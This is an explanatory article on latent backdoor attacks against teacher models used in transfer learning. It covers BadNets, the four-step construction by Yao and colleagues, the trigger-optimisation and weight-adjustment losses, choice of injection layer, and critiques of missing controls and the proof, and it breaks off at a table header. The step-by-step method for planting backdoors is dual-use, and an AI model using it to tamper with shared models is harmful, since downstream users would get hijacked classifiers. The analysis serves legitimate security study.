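# Latent backdoors in teacher models for transfer learning

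## Transfer learning, backdoors and the missing target class

A latent backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a pretrained neural network and that becomes active only after someone else builds a new model from it. For example, a company might download a face-recognition model trained on celebrities and adapt it to recognise its own employees. If the downloaded model carries a latent backdoor aimed at one employee, the company's system will learn that employee's face normally and recognise people correctly in ordinary photographs. But it will identify anyone as that employee if their photograph contains a small pattern that the attacker chose in advance.

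*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack and explained it with this celebrity-and-employee case. The attacker never touches the company's photographs or its training, and the celebrity model has no output for the employee. Earlier backdoors could not target a chosen person under those conditions because of how people adapt downloaded models.

### How a teacher becomes a student

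Transfer learning reuses a trained model for a new task. The pretrained model is called the teacher and the new one the student. An image classifier is a stack of $N$ layers, each of which combines the numbers output by the layer below using weights, the values that training adjusts. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the model's prediction is the class with the highest score. The numbers that a layer outputs for an image are that image's features at that layer. Features in lower layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in higher layers to more complex shapes.

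Building the student usually goes like this:

1. Copy the first $N-1$ layers of the teacher, weights included.
2. Leave out the teacher's last layer and put a new one in its place, with one output for each class in the student's task.
3. Freeze the first $K$ layers, so that training cannot change their weights.
4. Train the other $N-K$ layers on the student's own labelled images.

In symbols, if $T_K(x)$ stands for the features that the frozen layers output for an image $x$, and $g$ for everything above them, then the student is

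$$S(x) = g\big(T_K(x)\big)$$

and the company's training changes only $g$. It inherits $T_K$ exactly as the supplier made it.

The user chooses how many layers to freeze, from $K=N-1$, where training changes only the new output layer, to $K=0$, where it changes every layer (full fine-tuning). People freeze layers because they have few images and want to spend little on computing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, measured how much this helps. Their teacher was VGG-Face, a 16-layer model trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, and their student had to recognise 65 other people. With ten photographs per person, the student reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture with random starting weights did little better than guessing.

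A further experiment used more data (90 photographs per person for the faces) and compared freezing different numbers of the teacher's layers when the student learned to recognise faces, irises, traffic signs or flowers. The teachers for the last three tasks were trained on ImageNet, a general collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures.

| Student task | Only the last layer trained | Some layers frozen, best choice of $K$ | Full fine-tuning |
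|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16 layers) | 75.85% |
| Irises | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16 layers) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16 layers) | 94.39% |
| Flowers | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50 layers) | 95.59% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the face result to the similarity of the two tasks, since a teacher that already tells faces apart needs little adjustment. That explanation fits the iris result poorly, because a teacher trained on everyday objects has no special knowledge of irises. Scarce data is probably a better explanation, because the iris collection holds only about 16 images per person. Scarcity certainly mattered for faces. When Wang and colleagues cut the training set to 50 photographs per person, a student with 13 frozen layers fell to 19.1% accuracy, while one that trained only its last layer still reached 97.69%.

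Those figures are from 2018, and habits have shifted somewhat since. The official tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, still teaches both full fine-tuning and training only the last layer. *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017, last updated January 2025) trains a student to tell ants from bees with about 120 pictures of each. Training only the last layer takes about half as long on an ordinary processor. In the published run, it also scored 94.8% against 92.8% for full fine-tuning, a difference of about three pictures in the small validation set. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, treat full fine-tuning as the more realistic case and fault older attacks for assuming frozen layers. The choice affects security as well as accuracy, since retraining a layer can erase what an attacker put there.

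"Teacher" and "student" have a second meaning in machine learning. In knowledge distillation, a student learns to imitate a teacher's outputs and need not copy any of its layers. Jin and colleagues study models that users build by fine-tuning a copied network, but they also use a distillation term in their own training to keep a tampered network's outputs close to those of the original. Below, "teacher" means a model whose layers somebody copies, unless the text says otherwise.

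### What a backdoor is and how to measure one

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be as simple as a coloured square in the corner of a picture. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks a target class, $y_t$, and wants the model to assign every triggered input to it. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as success.

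The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits the first backdoor attack of this kind to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Their method works through the labels of the training data. The attacker takes some of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them, relabels the copies and trains the model on the originals and copies together. Write $A(x)$ for image $x$ with the trigger added, $F_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, $D$ for the training set and $D_p$ for the images that the attacker copied. For a targeted attack, training then looks for weights that solve

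$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in D_p} \ell\big(F_\theta(A(x)),\,y_t\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ grows as the model's prediction moves away from the label. The first sum teaches the honest task. The second teaches the model that the trigger means $y_t$, whatever else is in the picture. Nothing about the model's architecture changes, so a buyer who inspects the structure will find what the supplier promised.

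The buyer can also test the model's clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary, untriggered images that it classifies correctly. Gu and colleagues assumed that the buyer would reject any model below some required accuracy, so a backdoored model has to stay above that level. On handwritten digits, with one bright pixel as the trigger, they tried all 90 ways of making the model mistake one digit for another. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a model without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits were not given the false label.

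They then attacked a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and were meant to make the detector classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. It did so for between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

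Percentages like these are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Over $n$ test images,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(A(x_i)) = y_t\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The measure has a weakness when the test images include members of the target class, because the model may assign those to $y_t$ with no help from the trigger. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, which counts only images of other classes whose prediction the trigger changes:

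$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq y_t,\; F(x_i)\neq y_t,\; F(A(x_i)) = y_t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq y_t\}}$$

Attack success rate and flip rate can differ greatly. Jin and colleagues ran the 2019 latent backdoor against a fully fine-tuned student on a medical task with only two classes, tumour and no tumour. The attack success rate was 57%, which makes the attack sound partly effective, but the flip rate was only 1.9%. Readers of a security claim about a model with few classes need to know which of the two figures it gives.

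### From US signs to Swedish signs

All of this concerns a model that the buyer uses as delivered. Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when the buyer retrains the model, and the latent backdoor builds directly on that experiment.

In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign detector as the teacher and acted as a user who wants to recognise Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, the lower part of the network that scans the image for visual patterns, unchanged. The user then widens the output from three classes to five, because the Swedish collection has five kinds of sign, and trains the three fully connected layers at the top from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, the researchers put a US detector with no backdoor through the same process, then tested both students on Swedish signs with and without the trigger.

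| Change in accuracy when the trigger is added, in percentage points | Student of the honest teacher | Student of the backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Information signs | +2.4 | −11.6 |
| Mandatory signs | −4.8 | −22.3 |
| Prohibitory signs | −4.3 | −8.3 |
| Warning signs | −17.3 | −22.6 |
| Other signs | −2.4 | −17.2 |
| Average | −2.5 | −13.3 |

On signs without the trigger, the student of the backdoored teacher had an average accuracy of 74.9%, against 72.7% for the student of the clean teacher, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked the first. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other student's fell only to 70.2%.

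The student trained from a clean teacher is a necessary baseline, because a sticker covers part of the sign and can confuse any model. Gu and colleagues write that this clean student shows no similar drop in accuracy, which is true on average but not for every class. On warning signs, the sticker lowered the clean student's accuracy by 17.3 points and the backdoored student's by 22.6, so the sticker alone could explain most of the backdoored student's loss in that class. The results on mandatory signs are much stronger evidence of the backdoor's effect, because the clean student lost only 4.8 points while the backdoored student lost 22.3.

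*BadNets* then strengthened the effect by multiplying the incoming weights of three groups of neurons in the US teacher before the Swedish retraining. These neurons, in the last convolutional layer, became active only when the trigger was in the picture. With a factor of 20, the student scored 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. With a factor of 100, it scored 59.4% and 30.8%, but a user who knew that a student from a clean teacher scores 72.7% on clean signs would have good reason to reject it. The abstract reports a 25% drop in accuracy, which matches the gap on triggered signs between the student with 20-fold amplification and one from a clean teacher (45.1% against 70.2%). Without the amplification, that gap is 8.6 points (61.6% against 70.2%).

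### What survived and what did not

Gu and colleagues confirmed that the neurons that responded to the trigger in the US model also responded to it in the Swedish one. This was to be expected, since the user had left the convolutional layers unchanged.

The more interesting matter is why the retrained layers above went wrong, given that they had never seen a trigger. The arithmetic of training suggests an answer. Let $a_i$ be the output of a trigger neuron and $w_{ij}$ the weight that carries it to neuron $j$ in the first retrained layer. Training adjusts that weight in proportion to

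$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{ij}} = a_i\,\delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the error signal that reaches neuron $j$. If the trigger neuron is silent on every clean Swedish sign, then $a_i=0$ each time and training has no grounds to move $w_{ij}$, which stays near the random value it started with. When a triggered sign arrives, $a_i$ is suddenly large, and the student receives a strong push in a direction that nobody chose. Amplifying the neurons makes the push stronger. (They were probably not quite silent on clean signs, or amplification would not have cost clean accuracy.)

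The attacker could make the student worse but could not choose its answers. Gu and colleagues report only accuracies, not where the errors went, so the wrong answers may have clustered on one Swedish class. If they did, the user's random starting weights determined which class. The published activation maps come from a version of the US model whose trigger led to a random wrong label rather than a single target, which suggests that Gu and colleagues transferred that version. A model with "speed limit" as its target would not have let the attacker choose the student's answers either, because the user replaced the layers that contained the output for "speed limit". Accordingly, for success in transfer learning, Gu and colleagues required only that the student do well on clean images and disagree with an honest student on triggered ones.

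That is a nuisance for a traffic-sign system but close to useless for an attacker who wants to enter a building as a particular employee. Yao and colleagues describe two obstacles to a better attack. First, label poisoning requires a target label for the stamped photographs, and the celebrity teacher has none for the employee. Second, transfer learning replaces or changes part of the teacher, which may break any link the attacker has made. The attacker could add an output for the employee to the teacher and poison that, but a stranger's name in a list of celebrities would look suspicious, and the company discards the output layer anyway. Poisoning the student directly would require access to the company's own model in the short time between retraining and deployment.

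In *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the slides for their conference talk, Yao, Li and colleagues write that "Transfer Learning Breaks Backdoor Attacks" and that it wipes out a backdoor in the teacher. This is slightly overstated, because in the Swedish sign example the trigger still did damage after retraining, although the attacker could no longer control the model's answer. To restore that control, Yao and colleagues tied the trigger to the target's features instead of its label. The attacker must then find something inside a model trained only on celebrities that can represent an employee it has no output for, and attach a trigger to it before the company has trained anything.

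## How a latent backdoor is built into a teacher

The celebrity model has no output for the employee, but it computes features for any image, including the employee's photographs. Yao and colleagues build the latent backdoor from those features. The attacker chooses an internal layer of the teacher, records the features that the target's photographs produce there, and makes the trigger produce much the same features when added to any other photograph. This link between the trigger and the target's features needs no label, so the attacker can later remove the target from the teacher's outputs without breaking the link.

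The other idea is to choose an injection layer, $K_t$, that the user will probably freeze along with everything below it ($K_t \le K$), because retraining can erase the link. The student then computes the same features at that layer as the attacker's copy did, so it must give the same answer for any two images with identical features there, however the user trains the layers above.

The attacker does not control $K$ but may be able to influence it. In the scenario that Yao and colleagues describe, the supplier of the tampered teacher recommends which layers to freeze, and the user follows the recommendation. Honest suppliers also make such recommendations. At the time, tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended retraining only the last layer. The recommendation is therefore not a sign of tampering, but a user who follows it lets the supplier decide which layers the student inherits unchanged.

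The attacker also needs enough computing power to retrain the teacher, some images of the target, and some images of other things of the same kind (other faces, if the target is a face).

### The four steps

Yao and colleagues start from an honest teacher and alter it as follows:

1. Retrain the teacher temporarily on a task that includes the target class $y_t$.
2. Compute a trigger that makes other images resemble the target at layer $K_t$. The weights stay fixed.
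3. Adjust the weights so that the resemblance becomes closer. The trigger stays fixed.
4. Put the teacher's original output layer back, so that no label for $y_t$ remains.

The attacker first replaces the celebrity output layer with a temporary one whose classes are the employee and a group of other people. Training on this task presumably gives the network features that distinguish the employee from everyone else. Yao and colleagues consider this step especially important when the teacher's original task is very different from the student's. In their iris experiment, the teacher was a face-recognition model and the student had to identify people by their irises, so the attacker began by retraining the face model on iris images. Yao and colleagues did not test whether the attack would have worked without this retraining.

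They built latent backdoors for four student tasks:

| Student task | Teacher's original task | Images of the target | Other images | Earliest $K_t$ that worked well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 | 45 | 30,000 | 3 of 4 layers |
| US traffic signs | German traffic signs | 50 | 39,000 | 6 of 8 layers |
| Faces of 65 people | Faces of 2,622 other people | 45 | 3,000 | 14 of 16 layers |
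| Irises of 520 people | Faces of 2,622 people | 3 | 8,000 | 14 of 16 layers |

The attack needs less data than the fourth column suggests. The 3,000 other face images showed 31 people, and Yao and colleagues found that images of eight of them were enough for the attack to work every time. In a separate test, four images per person were also enough. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who has a few pictures of the target.

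### Computing the trigger

In the second step, the attacker decides where on the image the trigger will go and what shape it will have. The computer then works out the colours. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ means calculating

$$A(x) = (1-m)\circ x + m\circ\Delta$$

Here $m$ is a mask the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel that the trigger covers and a 0 everywhere else. $\Delta$ holds the trigger's colours, and $\circ$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and replaces it with the trigger's pixel where the mask is 1. In all the experiments, the mask was a square at the bottom right that covered 4% of the image, but the formula allows other shapes and positions.

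Let $T_{K_t}(x)$ stand for the features of image $x$ at the injection layer, $X$ for all the attacker's images and $X_t$ for those that show the target. The attacker looks for the trigger

$$\Delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Delta} \sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{x_t\in X_t} D\Big(T_{K_t}\big(A(x)\big),\; T_{K_t}(x_t)\Big)$$

where $D$ is the mean squared difference between two lists of features. In words, the computer tries different colours for the patch, and keeps adjusting them to bring the features of every image that carries the patch as close as possible to the features of clean images of the target.

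The double sum is less complicated than it looks. Call the features of one triggered image $u$ and those of the $n$ target images $v_1,\dots,v_n$, with mean $\phi$. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} D(u,v_j) = n\,D(u,\phi) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} D(v_j,\phi)$$

The last sum does not depend on the trigger, so the attacker can ignore it. Comparing a triggered image with every picture of the target is therefore equivalent to comparing it with their average.

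Suppose the layer outputs only two numbers, and two photographs of the employee give $(4,1)$ and $(6,3)$, which average to $(5,2)$. A stranger's photograph gives $(1,2)$, so its mean squared difference from the employee's average is 8. A well-chosen patch might move the stranger's features to $(3,2)$ and cut the difference to 2. In the real face model, the injection layer outputs 4,096 numbers, and one patch has to work on everybody's photograph.

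### Adjusting the weights

A patch alone will usually leave some distance between the triggered images and the target. In the third step, the attacker reduces it further by changing the network. The attacker first records the target's mean features,

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_t\in X_t} T_{K_t}(x_t)$$

and then trains the weights $\theta$ to lower the following loss for each image $x$ with its correct label $y$:

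$$J(\theta) = \ell\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D\Big(T_{K_t}\big(A(x)\big),\;\phi\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss for the clean image. The second is the distance between the features of the same image with the trigger added and the target's mean features. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

Both terms are necessary. The classification term alone would be normal training. If it were removed, the network could reach a distance of zero by giving every image the same features, with or without a trigger, which would make it useless. The classification term makes the network keep clean images of different people apart while the other term pulls their triggered versions together.

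Ordinary label poisoning, as in *BadNets*, also adds a second term to the training loss, but that term rewards the model for giving triggered images the label $y_t$. The latent backdoor's second term contains no label. It also stops at layer $K_t$, so it has no direct effect on the layers above. (The classification term can still change those layers, and the attacker does not care what happens to them.)

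### Restoring the original outputs

The network still has the temporary output layer, which includes the employee's name as a label. The attacker discards that layer and puts back the clean teacher's last layer, with its 2,622 celebrities. The finished teacher then has the architecture and list of classes that its supplier claims. Detectors that search for backdoors label by label have no label to check for the target, because the teacher no longer contains one.

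However, the restored last layer no longer quite matches the layers below it. It was trained on the clean teacher's features, and the attacker has since changed the layers that produce them by training those layers on another task. Yao (2020), in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that describes the method again, adds that the attacker can retrain the last layer on the original training set. Yao writes that this returns the teacher to its normal accuracy but doesn't report a measurement, and both accounts give accuracies only for students.

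That number would be useful, especially for the iris attack, where the attacker retrains a face model on irises and then sells it as a face model again. If the repair is imperfect, the tampered teacher should recognise celebrities less accurately than its documentation states, which a buyer could easily notice. If the repair is perfect, the honest and tampered teachers differ only in the values of their weights.

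### Why an arbitrary patch does not work

Computing the trigger is the most laborious part of building the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had success with simpler triggers, a single bright pixel and a plain yellow square, but random patches worked poorly when Yao and colleagues tried them on the traffic-sign task. All 100 randomly coloured patches had success rates below 20%, against 100% for the computed patch. The students' accuracy on clean signs also varied unpredictably from one random patch to the next. Yao later reports that plain white, yellow and blue patches did even worse, with success rates below 5.5%.

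The attacker adjusted the teacher's weights for the random patches too, since otherwise the students' clean accuracy would not have depended on the patch. So adjusting the weights was not enough by itself, and the computed patch must also help. According to Yao and colleagues, it places the triggered images fairly close to the target before the adjustment begins, which makes the adjustment more likely to converge on weights that satisfy both terms of the loss.

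A yellow square was probably good enough for *BadNets* because its network had an easier task. To classify a stop sign as "speed limit", a model only has to give "speed limit" the highest output score, and training can adjust every layer to achieve this. A latent backdoor instead has to reproduce hundreds or thousands of separate numbers at one internal layer. A later experiment by Jin and colleagues fits this explanation. When they poisoned a teacher through its labels, even arbitrary patterns such as random noise and a regular wave reached high success rates in the teacher, although retraining the whole network then largely removed their effect.

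The attack chooses the trigger's colours by an optimisation that depends on the target, the mask and the teacher, so the trigger will probably not look like a plain, single-colour sticker to someone inspecting images. A different target in the same teacher would have a different patch.

### How early the injection layer can be

An attacker wants $K_t$ to be as low as possible, because a backdoor in a low layer survives even if the user retrains much of the network. Yao and colleagues found that the lowest layer that worked well in the digit, face and iris models was the first fully connected one, where every output depends on all the outputs of the layer below. In the traffic-sign model, it was the last convolutional layer. The success rate fell sharply at lower layers.

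They attribute this to the size of the early convolutional layers' output, which they put at about 25,000 numbers for the face model. With output that large, the weight adjustment often fails to converge with the data and computing power they had. They add that an attacker with far more of both might succeed at earlier layers.

The architecture tables in the appendix support this explanation only in part. In the face model, size is a plausible obstacle. The figure of 25,000 matches the output of layer 13, the last convolutional layer ($7\times7\times512 = 25{,}088$). The next layer, which is the earliest one that worked, outputs 4,096 numbers, while the first layer outputs about 3.2 million.

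The attack worked poorly on the digit model, even though its second layer outputs at most 1,568 numbers, depending on how the network treats the edges of the image. In the face model, the attacker successfully matched 4,096, so the number of outputs alone cannot explain the difference. A smaller network has less freedom to rearrange its features, which may be part of the explanation.

The position of the trigger probably matters as well. A feature in a convolutional layer depends on only a part of the image, and the lower the layer, the smaller that part. Consider a feature that depends on the top left of the image when the trigger sits at the bottom right. The mask is 0 everywhere in the part that this feature depends on, so for that feature

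$$T_{K_t}\big(A(x)\big) = T_{K_t}(x)$$

The trigger cannot change this feature, whatever colours the attacker chooses. The feature can match the target's only if it also matches for clean images, and the classification term works against that.

Given the dimensions in the appendix, a corner square covering 4% of the image can affect only about a quarter of the positions in the digit model's second layer and about half of those in layer 13 of the face model. It can affect every feature at the first fully connected layer, where the attack begins to work in three of the four models. In the fourth, the traffic-sign model, the attack worked at the sixth and last convolutional layer. Each feature there depends on a patch up to 36 pixels wide, which would cover most of a small picture, but the appendix does not give the pictures' size.

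Neither explanation makes the first fully connected layer a safe boundary. The limit comes from work with one kind of trigger and the resources of a university laboratory in 2019. In Yao's method, the attacker chooses $K_t$ by trial and error, setting a minimum success rate and looking for the lowest layer that reaches it. A user also has no formula for working out how low an attacker could go in a particular teacher.

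### The missing control

The experiments leave out a comparison that a buyer would very much want to see. On traffic signs, the published results cover only half of the possible combinations:

| | Honest teacher | Teacher with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | Not reported | Under 20% |
| Computed patch | Not reported | 100% |

The right-hand column shows that the patch matters, but not whether the tampering does. To test that, one would have to train a student from an untampered teacher, show it images with the computed patch and count how many it assigns to the target. Yao and colleagues did train students from untampered teachers, but they report only how accurately those students classified clean images. Neither the appendix nor the dissertation reports the test. In an earlier, similar comparison by Gu and colleagues using Swedish signs, the sticker alone explained much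 of the damage in one class.

There is good reason to suspect that the lower left cell is not zero. In the second step, before adjusting the weights, the attacker computes a patch that makes the network misclassify other images as the target. At that point, only the temporary retraining has changed the network. If that retraining changes the features only a little, the same patch may well cause the same errors in a clean teacher, and then in every student that freezes the relevant layers.

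An attack of this general kind already existed. Wang and colleagues had shown in 2018 that one can fool students by imitating features in a teacher that nobody has altered. (Yao, Zheng and Zhao, three of the four people behind the latent backdoor, were among them.) Their attacker cannot change the teacher but can download it and read its weights. The attacker takes a source image $x_s$, such as a photograph of the attacker, and a target image $x_t$ of the person to impersonate, and looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

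$$\min_{x'}\; D\big(T_K(x'),\,T_K(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x_s)<P$$

The function $d$ measures how visibly the altered image differs from the source, and $P$ is the largest difference allowed. Apart from this limit, the objective is nearly the same as the one used to generate the latent backdoor's trigger. In both cases, the attacker changes pixels until an image has the target's features at a chosen layer.

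Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of source and target images per task, with changes too faint for them to see:

| Student task | Layers frozen | Altered images that the student assigned to the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% |

So a student that retrains only its last layer can be easy to fool even when its teacher has not been tampered with. The features it keeps from the teacher make this possible. When Wang and colleagues instead altered images to fool the teacher's output layer, fewer than 0.3% of the images also fooled the students, even when any wrong answer counted as a success.

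*Headless Horseman* (2020) also supports the suspicion, but less strongly than the face and iris results do. It describes an attack that uses only the victim's feature extractor, needs no information about the victim's classes, and lowered an image classifier's accuracy by over 40%. This is weaker support because making a model wrong is easier than making it name a particular person.

None of this shows how well the computed patch would work on a student of a teacher without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues calculated a new change for each pair of images, which took about two minutes on a graphics processor, and they could spread it over the whole picture. Finding one small patch that works on every picture is harder. But they had to keep their changes invisible, while the latent backdoor's patch can use any colours inside its square. It is not obvious which difference matters more.

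Wang and colleagues' layer-by-layer results also bear on the limits of $K_t$. In the untouched face model, imitating the target at layer 13 or above fooled the student in more than 88.4% of cases, but at layer 10 or below the rate dropped to 1.2%. They explain that low layers respond to lines and edges, which are hard to imitate with faint changes. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' difficulties in the early layers. But layer 13 has 25,088 outputs and is just below the earliest layer at which the latent backdoor worked well. Matching it was feasible when the changes could cover the whole image, so the large number of outputs probably didn't keep a corner patch from working well there. The comparison is loose, because matching a single pair of images is an easier problem.

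Nor would keeping the teacher's identity secret give much protection against this older attack. Where a student trains only its last layer, its output scores before the final conversion to probabilities are

$$S(x) = W_N\,T_{N-1}(x) + b_N$$

with weights $W_N$ and a fixed list of offsets $b_N$. For each candidate teacher, Wang and colleagues made an image whose features at layer $N-1$ are close to zero, which leaves little but the offsets. The student's outputs are then unusually even across classes, but only if the candidate is the right one. They measured the unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth and which runs from 0 to 1. For seven students with seven different teachers, it was at most 0.058 when the guess was right and at least 0.443 when it was wrong.

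The right defence for someone using a downloaded model depends on the result of the missing control, which would test the patch on students of the honest teacher. If the patch works almost as well on those students, the attacker only needs to read a public model, not tamper with one. Checking where the file came from or whether somebody has altered it would then do little to stop the attack, and the user would have to defend against it when training and testing the student. If the patch does almost nothing without the weight adjustment, the danger comes from the supply chain, and using a verified copy of an honest teacher removes it.

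The latent backdoor disappears when the user retrains layers at or below $K_t$, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. Retraining would undo the attacker's changes to the weights, but it would also change the features that a patch computed on a clean teacher relies on. For example, the flower student was built from a clean teacher by retraining every layer, and Wang and colleagues' attack on it failed almost completely.

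A proper control would have two versions. In the simpler one, the experimenter applies the attacker's recorded trigger to a student of the honest teacher, trained on the same images with the same layers frozen. This shows how much of the attack depends on the altered weights. But the trigger fits a network that has been through the temporary retraining, so it may fail on the honest teacher merely because it suits slightly different features. In the stricter version, the experimenter computes a new trigger on the honest teacher and tests that one. Its success rate would show what an attacker can do without supplying the teacher. Without these figures, the success rates of the 2019 attack are an upper limit on what the tampering adds, which could be much less.

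## How the student's own training completes the backdoor

The company trains its student on clean, correctly labeled photographs of its staff. Even so, this training turns the latent backdoor into a live one, which the trigger can set off.

This happens because training has to teach the student which features belong to which person. Take the simplest case, in which the company trains only a new output layer. Write $w_j$ for the weights of class $j$, $z$ for the features of one photograph of the employee, and $p_j$ for the probability that the student currently gives to class $j$. One step of ordinary training on that photograph changes the weights as follows:

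$$w_{y_t} \leftarrow w_{y_t} + \eta\,(1-p_{y_t})\,z, \qquad w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,p_j\,z \quad (j\neq y_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Now consider a stranger's photograph with the trigger, and call its features $u$. The same step raises the stranger's score for the employee by $\eta(1-p_{y_t})\,z\cdot u$ and lowers the score for every other class $j$ by $\eta\,p_j\,z\cdot u$. The attacker has made $u$ nearly equal to $z$, so $z\cdot u$ is large and positive. Each honest photograph of the employee therefore also trains the student to give the employee's name to triggered photographs. Photographs of colleagues with similar features pull the other way, but training has to overcome that pull anyway if the student is to recognise the employee at all.

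Training did not help the backdoor in the Swedish sign experiment in this way, probably because the backdoor's trigger neurons hardly responded to clean images. The latent backdoor instead uses features that clean photographs of the target are certain to have.

Training the upper layers carefully does not protect against the backdoor. The training loss keeps falling as the employee's score rises further above the others, so a longer or better training run also tends to strengthen the response to the trigger.

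### The lemma and its gap

Yao and colleagues state as a lemma that if the user freezes at least the first $K_t$ layers and $y_t$ is one of the student's classes, the latent backdoor will, "with a high probability", become a live backdoor in the student.

Their proof relies on the fact that identical features at a frozen layer produce identical outputs. Triggered images and clean images of the target have very similar features at layer $K_t$, so Yao and colleagues conclude that the student will classify them alike, however the user trains the upper layers. If the student classifies clean images accurately, it will assign triggered images to $y_t$ with the same probability as clean images of the target.

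The step from similar features to the same answer is the weak one. Inputs with slightly different features can still get different answers, because the upper layers can magnify the difference or the boundary between two classes can fall between them.

A condition on the size of the gap repairs the argument. Let $h(z)$ be the list of class scores that the student's upper layers compute from features $z$ at layer $K_t$. Let $M$ be the margin at the target's mean features $\phi$, meaning the target's score minus the next highest score. Let $L$ be the most by which the upper layers can stretch a distance, so that $\lVert h(u)-h(\phi)\rVert \le L\,\lVert u-\phi\rVert$. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it can shrink by at most $\sqrt2$ times the change in the whole list. The student is therefore certain to assign the triggered image to the target if

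$$M > \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert u-\phi\rVert$$

Jin and colleagues use an inequality of this form for a different purpose, to show when a trigger leaves a model's prediction unchanged. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack that does not meet it may still work.

The attacker controls only the distance $\lVert u-\phi\rVert$ and must set it before the user's training determines $M$ and $L$. A small attacker's loss can still leave a large distance, because the loss averages the squared differences over all the features. In the face model, which has 4,096 features at the injection layer, a difference of 0.1 in each feature gives a mean squared difference of only 0.01 but a distance of 6.4. Yao and colleagues report success rates but not the remaining distances or the students' margins. The "high probability" in the lemma therefore rests on their experiments, not on the proof.

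The proof also assumes that clean images of the target stay near $\phi$ while the attacker adjusts the weights. The loss pulls triggered images towards $\phi$ but does not keep the target's clean images there. If the attacker records $\phi$ only once, the clean images may drift away, and the student will learn their new position instead of the one the triggered images were trained to match. Updating $\phi$ during the adjustment would avoid this. The paper's notation could mean that $\phi$ is either recorded once or updated.

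### A two-feature example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Suppose the injection layer outputs two features, and the target's clean photographs average $(4,0)$ while a colleague's average $(0,4)$. The student has learned the weights $(1,0)$ for the target and $(0,1)$ for the colleague, so the target's score is the first feature and the colleague's score is the second. At the target's average, the scores are 4 and 0, a margin of 4.

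A stranger's photograph with the trigger has the features $(3.8,0.3)$. Its distance from the target's centre is

$$\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.36$$

These weights don't stretch distances, so $L=1$ and the margin can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\times0.36\approx0.51$. The actual scores are 3.8 and 0.3, so the margin has fallen from 4 to 3.5, and the student identifies the stranger as the target.

Now suppose the company also employs someone who looks like the target and whose photographs average $(3.7,0.3)$. The teacher and the trigger haven't changed, so the triggered photograph is still 0.36 from the target's centre, but it is only 0.10 from the lookalike's. A student that picks the nearest centre would give the stranger the lookalike's name, although it can still tell the two employees apart in typical photographs. An attacker who doesn't know whom else the company will add to the system cannot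 rule this out.

### If the student lacks the target class

Suppose instead that the company never adds the target, so the student has no class with the weights $(1,0)$. Its two classes are the first colleague, with weights $(0,1)$, and another person, with weights $(0.6,0.6)$. The triggered photograph scores 0.3 for the colleague and 2.46 for the other person, so the student picks the other person. If that person's weights were $(-0.5,0.5)$, their score would be −1.75 and the student would pick the colleague.

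If the student has no class for the attacker's target, the trigger still moves photographs to the same region, but the company's other classes determine which label that region gets. Because triggered photographs end up close together, the student may well give most of them the same wrong label, though not one the attacker chose. Yao and colleagues drew every target from the student's own classes, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

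Yao writes that the class must match the attacker's target "in value, not by name". For example, a backdoor aimed at Elon Musk works whether the student's label is "Musk" or "Tesla Founder". Training uses only the photographs and their class numbers, not the label names, so replacing employees' names with codes would not protect them.

The same meaning may not be enough if the pictures look very different. Jin and colleagues tested this with an attack of their own, designed to survive full fine-tuning, whose target was the digit 2. They prepared it with photographs of house numbers and then tried different students:

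| Images used to train the student | Images used to test it | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
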